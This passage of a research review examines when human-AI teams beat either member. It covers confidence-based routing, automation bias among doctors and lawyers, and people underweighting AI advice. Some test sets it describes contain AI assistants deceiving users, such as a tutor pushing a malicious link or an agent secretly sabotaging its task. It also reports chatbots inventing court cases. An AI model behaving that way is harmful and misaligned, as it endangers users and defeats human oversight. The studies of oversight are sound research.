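More important in practice, the theorem doesn't apply to a team that has learned from past cases how to combine its members' answers. Anyone with records of the questions in the table would know to answer "yes" when the members' answers were 60% and 30%, and would get all 24 right. Steyvers and colleagues' statistical model learned this way, from images with known answers. On the most distorted images, person–AI pairs were 63.6% accurate when the model used only their chosen labels. When it also used both members' confidence and learned which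 categories each tended to confuse, accuracy rose to 74.8%.

Peng and colleagues name further ways around the theorem. If the members' errors are independent, a majority vote among several judges can be reliably better than one judge. If the score is squared error instead of the number of right answers, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the weaker member. The theorem also doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, or to teams that produce a set of candidate answers instead of one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method in which people and AI jointly build candidate sets that outperform those of either alone.

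### What happened when confidence decided who answered

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured the potential gain and how much of it a practical rule could capture. They assembled 1,886 questions on finding facts, reading long texts, solving puzzles, graduate-level science and detecting deception by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and they used its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 online workers and used the majority of three answers for each question.

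The researchers dropped one set of 300 factual questions on which the AI was 98.3% accurate, and used 40% of the rest to tune their rules. On the remaining 952 questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%.

| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
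| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, which is 8.9% of the test and 29% of the AI's 296 mistakes. A team that always took the right answer when either had it would therefore have scored 77.8%. If people's errors and the AI's had been unrelated, there would have been about 148 such questions, so the possible gain was over 40% smaller because both tended to get the same questions wrong.

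The researchers then tried routing by confidence. The simplest version keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses the people's answer. Other versions also use people's confidence. The best version scored 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. That is four questions, far too few to distinguish from luck in a study of this size. It used the people's answer on only 9 of the 85 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong answers from people.

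The table explains most of this failure. The AI was least confident on questions that nobody got right, and giving those to people gains nothing. It was more confident on the questions where people could have helped, and its confidence on them overlapped with its confidence on questions it got right. Raising the threshold far enough to catch more of the 85 would also give people many questions that only the AI could answer. Even a threshold chosen after seeing the test results would have reached only 69.5%.

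Better calibration would not necessarily help. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini came close to this on the deception questions, where its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Those questions made up 19% of the test but a third of the cases where only the human was right. On one set of questions, about whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, taking each answer from whoever was right would have added 21.9 points to the AI's score, while routing by confidence added none.

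The type of question may be a better guide than confidence to who is right. In one set of deception transcripts, people caught assistants that were coaxing someone to reveal an email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. In the fact-finding set, all the questions that only people got right needed just one search, while the AI did better on questions that required a chain of facts. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after the fact and did not test a rule based on them.

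The 8.9% figure applies to this model and these participants, who were laypeople. Experts might have corrected more of the science answers. The instructions also let participants consult other AI tools if they didn't rely on them exclusively, which could have made their mistakes more like the AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a larger potential gain of 12.7% with 416 raters and a different model, but their routing rules still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

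### Two candidate answers, or a question split into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more useful on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one version, new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split the question into parts and answered each one, people helped with any part where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI then assembled the final answer. The table shows how many of the 122 low-confidence test questions each approach got right, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

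| Type of question | Total | People alone | AI alone | People shown two candidates | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
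| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

When accuracy was counted person by person instead of by majority vote, it rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with two candidates. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question in 122 behind. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. So the candidates mostly helped people find answers the AI already had, and added little to what the AI could do alone.

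Splitting questions worked best when the parts were separate searches, as in the fact-finding set, where people resolved individual steps and the AI combined the results. Human input contributed little to the improvement on long texts, because the AI handled more than 99% of those parts itself. On the science questions, the AI was sometimes highly confident in every part and still reached the wrong conclusion.

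The method got all 17 deception questions wrong because the AI split up the wrong problem. One transcript showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

When the researchers added the assisted answers to their routing rules, the best scores on all 952 questions were 69.3% with two candidates and 69.2% with split questions, practically the same as without assistance.

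## Why do people follow wrong AI advice?

A team loses part of its potential gain each time a person gives up a correct answer because the AI disagrees. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

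People make an error of commission when they act on something the system got wrong, and an error of omission when they miss something because the system didn't point it out. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites an example of commission. Clinicians reading heart tracings accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. The deception transcript that GPT-5-mini broke into questions about gardening is closer to omission, since none of those questions pointed to the malicious link. Experiments mostly measure commission, because the AI in them usually answers every question.

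### Competing explanations

One proposed cause is that people want to save effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have. If that is the main cause, paying people to be accurate should make them follow wrong advice less often.

Another possible reason is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they see. If so, people who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's should follow wrong advice less often. A third possibility is that people mistake fluent writing for competence, in which case a well-written paragraph from an LLM should mislead them more than a label alone would.

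As discussed earlier, people may also reasonably follow wrong advice because they can't tell when a usually reliable AI is mistaken. If so, people who know the subject well will follow wrong advice less often, because they have more knowledge to check it against.

### How a steady average can hide lost corrections

Shi and colleagues, whose estimate of the potential gain is in the previous section, also measured how AI help affects people's ability to catch AI mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets covering skills needed to oversee AI, such as checking facts, detecting deception and recognising unsafe plans. At least three people judged each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer as the group's answer.

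Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%. On 15.5% of the questions, Sonnet was right and the person was wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. With Google's Gemini in place of Sonnet, that score would have been 76.6%. People's errors correlated less with a model's errors (about 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), in line with what Steyvers and colleagues found for images.

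The researchers then adapted two kinds of help that Xu and colleagues had tested. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers, and in the other, Gemini split the questions into parts. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the split questions.

However, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. The table applies the published percentages for Sonnet to 1,000 questions to show how the average stayed steady despite this drop.

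| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and lost 56 on questions it got wrong, so their total fell by only 8. But a team that already has Sonnet's answers doesn't benefit from the 48, and the 56 are 44% of the corrections people could have offered. Losing them lowers the best possible score from choosing between Sonnet's answers and people's from 78.0% to about 72%. With Gemini, people gained 11.5 percentage points on the questions it got right. There were more of those, so the overall score rose even though people corrected about two-fifths fewer of its mistakes.

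The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about fairness, while the candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on fact-finding. In judging detailed plans for AI agents, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with the candidates and 84.9% with the split questions. With help, they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans but missed more of the unsafe ones.

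Shi and colleagues put Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid its confidence to keep people from deferring to its top candidate, but this didn't work. When the top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of deception questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies someone had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random. Anchoring on the first answer can't explain this, since the order was random. Sonnet may have written a more convincing rationale for its top candidate, or the wrong answers that a model tends to choose may also appeal to people.

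Splitting the questions into parts left people with little to do. On a test of knowledge about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons are not a randomised experiment. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small, with only 11 people judging the agents' plans without help. But if the assisted groups were just less able, they should have done worse on every kind of question. Instead, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following the AI.

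On two of the datasets, the versions of Sonnet and Gemini that the researchers tested alone could search the web, but the versions that helped people could not. People may therefore have seen wrong advice on questions the searching model got right, which could explain much of the 26-point fall on fact-finding. The 20.6% and 21.8% are also only approximate measures of over-reliance, because the researchers sorted the questions by the answers the models gave when tested alone, not by the advice people saw. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the study can't show which kind was better.

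On the culture questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those from the split-question group. The researchers later corrected this error, which had created most of the apparent advantage of splitting the questions.

Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards did not recover the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was still the 0.3-point loss mentioned earlier. The confidence measures were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a pair with one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and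 Gemini's about 68%. Agreement among people would be higher for the right one about 64% of the time.

The split questions also made people more confident, so a rule that preferred the more confident side chose people's answers more often. The rule's choices were 0.5 points less accurate than when people had no help, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

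Confidence also matters when people decide whether to answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In each of five experiments, the researchers gave a random subset of participants access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

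In the first four experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI, but in the last its answer appeared automatically. From the second experiment on, participants saw recorded wrong answers instead of live ones. The last three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
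|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the last three experiments. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers even to questions they would otherwise have got right. Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

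The risk of losing money helped somewhat. People who faced it asked the AI slightly less often, 4.5 times instead of 5.3 in the third experiment, and gave more correct answers. In the last two experiments, they also said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments showed that.

So people follow wrong AI advice partly to save effort, since they can rely more on their own judgment when money is at stake. But money closed only a small part of the gap. Under the payment rule in the third experiment, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average person without it. Larger sums might work better, since the participants' basic pay was only £0.30.

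The last experiment also shows that advice can affect people who didn't seek it. Participants nearly stopped answering "I don't know" even when the AI's answer appeared without their asking, as it now does in many search engines. The effect therefore can't be explained by only people who had already decided to trust the AI asking for its answer.

Because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, they could measure the harm directly from any change in accuracy. Good advice would have given people with AI a good reason to answer more questions and feel more confident, and would probably have raised their scores. Choosing these questions also gave the researchers many cases of wrong advice, which are rare when an AI is accurate.

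Whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person knows at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Someone who has usually seen AI get facts right has some reason to believe it about a film. Three newer models failed the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right, so expecting correct answers would have been reasonable with a better AI.

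The experiments also don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the error rate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. They also don't establish why this happens. People may trust the AI, feel less exposed when they have something to write down, or stop doubting once they read a fluent answer.

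### Doctors with faulty advice

Participants in the film experiments had no special knowledge and little reason to care, but professionals follow wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known demonstration, a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

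Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of the gap comes from the benefit of correct suggestions, so it overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone. The AI was also simulated, so its error rate of 12 in 40 isn't evidence of how often a real product errs.

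In this study, a bare rating was enough to mislead people, which suggests that fluent language isn't the main reason they follow wrong AI advice. An LLM's prose might make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Experience made a clearer difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The groups were very small, but both studies fit the view that people rely more on advice when they have less knowledge to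 judge it by.

Another mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that when trainee radiologists changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had shown them something they had missed as that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Changing a rating may involve another look at the image, while a change in confidence alone may be little more than reassurance. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these accounts suggest that no single mechanism explains every change.

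Two randomised trials tested how doctors respond to faulty advice from an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases for half of the physicians, and gave the other half advice without errors.

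Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given faulty advice in half the cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If scores on the other half didn't change, the faulty advice lowered scores on the cases it affected by an average of about 28 points. The course evidently didn't stop wrong advice from influencing the doctors. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice left them worse off than no advice.

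In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of them. Doctors who also saw a reliability rating for each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that some doctors knew enough to reject the wrong advice but needed help noticing it. But the ratings came from three other LLMs, so some doctors may have followed those instead.

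The pattern is similar outside diagnosis from written cases. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and their confidence did not track whether it was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations.

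### When a citation seems to support the mistake

Some wrong advice comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that searches medical documents and cites them in its answers. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

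Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so people did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone.

In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA was wrong. When the physician thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). These physicians seem to have read the evidence and been misled by it; they weren't accepting everything they were shown.

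The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign whether the citations looked supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. Some questions may also have been harder, with both the sources and the right answer more open to dispute.

Anchoring on the AI's answer can't fully explain these results, because every physician in the study had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. They still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers, about a third, when CORA was wrong. In the film experiments, where people had not recorded an answer first, about two-thirds of correct answers were lost. Answering first may offer some protection, but the comparison can't prove it, because dermatologists answering questions in their own field differ in too many other ways from online workers trying to remember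 a turtle's colour.

Under-reliance accounted for more errors than over-reliance here. The physicians left 61 of their mistakes uncorrected by rejecting right advice and lost 17 correct answers by following wrong advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from other doctors' notes. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because a doctor who accepts a plausible assessment may write much the same note as one who reaches it independently. We also can't tell from similar notes what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

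### Invented cases in court

Court filings contain many examples of over-reliance in real work, but they can't be used to calculate how common it is. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for submitting a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year.

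Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

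A senior Crown prosecutor in Britain recently cited a precedent that didn't exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that the reference apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor got AI advice from an ordinary search, much like participants in the last film experiment.

These errors are easier to check for than the radiologists' errors. A lawyer can look up a citation and will usually find out if the case was invented, whereas a radiologist has to judge a difficult image and may have nothing else to consult. That makes saving effort a more plausible explanation here than being unable to tell good advice from bad, although checking every citation takes time that the AI was supposed to save. People without legal training may also not know where to look, or that AI invents cases.

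The database can't show how often any of this happens. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that only instances that someone caught and a court reported are visible.

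Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings used AI and how many invented citations nobody noticed. Without those numbers, the tripling since December 2025 could come from wider use of AI, better detection or judges writing about the problem more often. Lawyers could even have become more careful while the count rose. It's also unclear from the records whether newer AI systems cause fewer of these errors, because the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers.

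## Why do people reject correct AI advice?

The physicians who used CORA made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Under-reliance was also common in the clinical studies in the first section.

There are three main explanations. People may give their own opinion extra weight against any adviser, human or machine. They may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's and stop using it after seeing it err, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Or they may overrate their own evidence, so that even advice from a source they trust doesn't change their answer enough. Publishing an AI's good track record might therefore persuade someone who distrusts it, but it won't do much for someone who already believes the record and is too sure of their own answer.

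### Distrust of advisers and distrust of algorithms

People favour their own evidence even when no AI is involved. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2022), people guessed the mix of coloured balls in an urn after drawing some themselves and learning what a partner had drawn. A partner's draw is exactly as informative as one's own, but people's guesses responded much less to it, even when they had watched the partner draw. Neither differences in skill nor distrust of machines can explain this. People therefore probably reject some AI advice because they resist advice in general.

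*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well MBA students would do. They were less likely to choose the model if they had watched it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

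The later paper *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier result because participants in the 2019 study had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. But their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, which is closer to the usual position of someone with an AI adviser.

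*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls it unsettled whether people treat AI advice differently from human advice, and cites evidence on both sides. Madhavan and Wiegmann reported that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rate. Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice, labelled some of it as coming from an AI, and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label.

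Losing trust in an AI after seeing it fail can also be sensible. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game. In one game, an AI interrupted a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

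Muting their AI teammates usually helped the teams, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving the AI on. Teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than someone with perfect foresight would have. The AI players' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a bad answer was useful evidence of how accurate a team's AI teammate was.

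### Weighing two opinions in log-odds

Economists separate distrust from overconfidence by estimating how much weight people give to each source of evidence. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. An AI then estimates a 90% chance of "yes", or odds of 9 to 1 in favour, while a person's own evidence supports only a 20% chance, or 4 to 1 against. If the two sources are independent, multiplying the odds combines them correctly and gives 9 to 4 in favour, or a 69% chance of "yes".

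Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to attach a weight to each source:

log-odds of final belief = *b* × log-odds from the AI + *c* × log-odds from own evidence

An ideal reasoner with independent sources has *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. A person with *b* below 1 gives the AI's evidence too little weight, and a person with *c* above 1 gives their own evidence too much. The table applies the weights from two experiments, one with radiologists and one with online fact-checkers, to the same example.

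| | *b* | *c* | AI's contribution | Own contribution | Total | Final belief in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | +2.20 | −1.39 | +0.81 | 69% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | +0.57 | −1.22 | −0.65 | 34% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | +1.76 | −2.22 | −0.46 | 39% |

A person using either group's weights would answer "no" when the evidence favours "yes". With the radiologists' weights, they would treat the AI's 90% as if it were only 64% and leave their own evidence almost unchanged. With the fact-checkers' weights, they would take the AI's estimate nearly at face value but treat their own evidence, which supports a 20% chance, as if it supported 10%.

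An ideal reasoner whose own evidence puts the probability of "yes" at 20% should switch to "yes" whenever the AI's estimate is above 80%. With the fact-checkers' weights, the AI's estimate would have to be above 94% to change the answer, and with the radiologists' weights, above 99%.

If a person answers "yes" whenever their final belief is above 50%, halving *b* would lead to the same answers as doubling *c*. Researchers therefore can't tell distrust of the AI from overconfidence just by recording which advice people accept or reject. They also have to ask people for probabilities. Even then, a low *b* doesn't show whether people distrust algorithms in particular or would discount any adviser. To find out, researchers would have to compare responses to the same advice from a human, which neither experiment did.

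### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with an AI's probability estimates and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. In two of the three versions of the experiment, 68 radiologists read the same cases both with and without the AI, which let the researchers estimate how each radiologist combined their own judgment with the AI's estimates.

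The researchers judged accuracy by the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. For the two broad findings in the main analysis, the average error was 22.6 percentage points when the radiologists had neither the AI's estimates nor the clinical history. Access to the AI raised this error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while the history reduced it by 0.9 points. So the radiologists could benefit from extra information, at least when it was the kind they were used to interpreting.

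The radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88. Ignorance of the AI's quality does not obviously explain this. Before the experiment, the researchers had told the radiologists how the AI compared with radiologists in earlier tests and shown them 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice, so people can evidently think well of an AI and still give its advice little weight. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

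The 0.26 figure probably overstates the mistake. The AI and the radiologist assessed the same X-ray, so some of the AI's evidence repeated what the radiologist already had, and an ideal reasoner would discount that part. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only what the AI added to the radiologists' own evidence, they estimated its weight at 0.53. That is still about half of what it should be, although this version of the model fitted the data less well.

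Underweighting alone also can't explain why the average gain was zero, because a person who gives good advice too little weight should still gain something from it. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent and hurt their performance when it was uncertain. The researchers attribute this to radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

### An average gain of half a point, or none

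Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and reported that their accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. The original analysis found no average improvement, but it measured something different.

The original analysis measures how far each stated probability was from the specialists' verdict. Martin counts how often the radiologist and the specialists were on the same side of 50%. Suppose a radiologist's estimate for one absent finding falls from 55% to 45%, and the estimate for another absent finding rises from 5% to 15%. Martin counts the first change as a corrected mistake. The second doesn't affect the count because the answer is still right. In the original analysis, the two changes cancel out. The AI could therefore have increased the number of correct answers without reducing the average error in the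 probabilities.

The analyses also cover different findings, but that can't be the main reason for the discrepancy, because Agarwal and colleagues also found no improvement in the probabilities when they pooled 13 of the 15 findings for which the AI gave estimates. Martin included all 15, most of them less common than the two in the original analysis. Answering "absent" is usually right for a rare finding, which helps explain why accuracy was already above 90%.

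A gain of 0.52 points means correcting about one mistake in 19. Martin gives no margin of error, so even this small gain could be due to chance.

Radiologists also varied widely around the average, and 48% of them improved with the AI on the two main findings. In an earlier analysis of 140 of them, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that how well radiologists did alone did not consistently predict how much they would gain. Martin found a clearer pattern by also considering calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy.

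Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate alone gained more from the AI, by 0.69 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy. Among those with similar accuracy, better-calibrated radiologists gained more, by 0.49 points per standard deviation of calibration. This makes sense because a less accurate radiologist has more mistakes to correct, and one who knows how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

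The calibration result is the less secure of the two. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a different measure, which compares stated probabilities with how often the finding was present. He had not preregistered the analysis, and he co-authored the online study that first reported the pattern. But the result suggests that misplaced confidence stops some professionals from using good advice, even if the average radiologist gave roughly the right weight to their own evidence.

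### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

Overconfidence was the main problem in a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 online participants to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. After each statement, they learned whether they and the AI had been right.

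Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, about what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%), though they did not always follow it. They would have done better to follow the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. When the AI was unsure, they did better than it could have alone. For example, when the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

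People were also far too sure of themselves, since 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true, and 16% of those they rated as definitely true were false.

To find out what people's own evidence was worth, the researchers used judgments from a second round, in which new participants assessed some statements without seeing the AI's estimate. The estimated weights were 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on people's own.

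The researchers then calculated how much correcting these mistakes would have improved people's accuracy. Weighing all the evidence perfectly would have added 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI 0.1. These people gave the AI's advice nearly as much weight as it deserved but were too confident in what they had found themselves.

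The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI was more certain, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. Checking less would be reasonable if they then followed the AI, but they still overruled its confident estimates too often, giving too much weight to evidence they had spent less time gathering.

The lost effort did surprisingly little harm. When the AI thought a statement was probably false, the evidence people collected themselves was right 2.7 percentage points less often if they were shown the AI's estimate. Across all statements, the difference was only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. People went wrong mainly in how they used their evidence, and much less by collecting too little of it.

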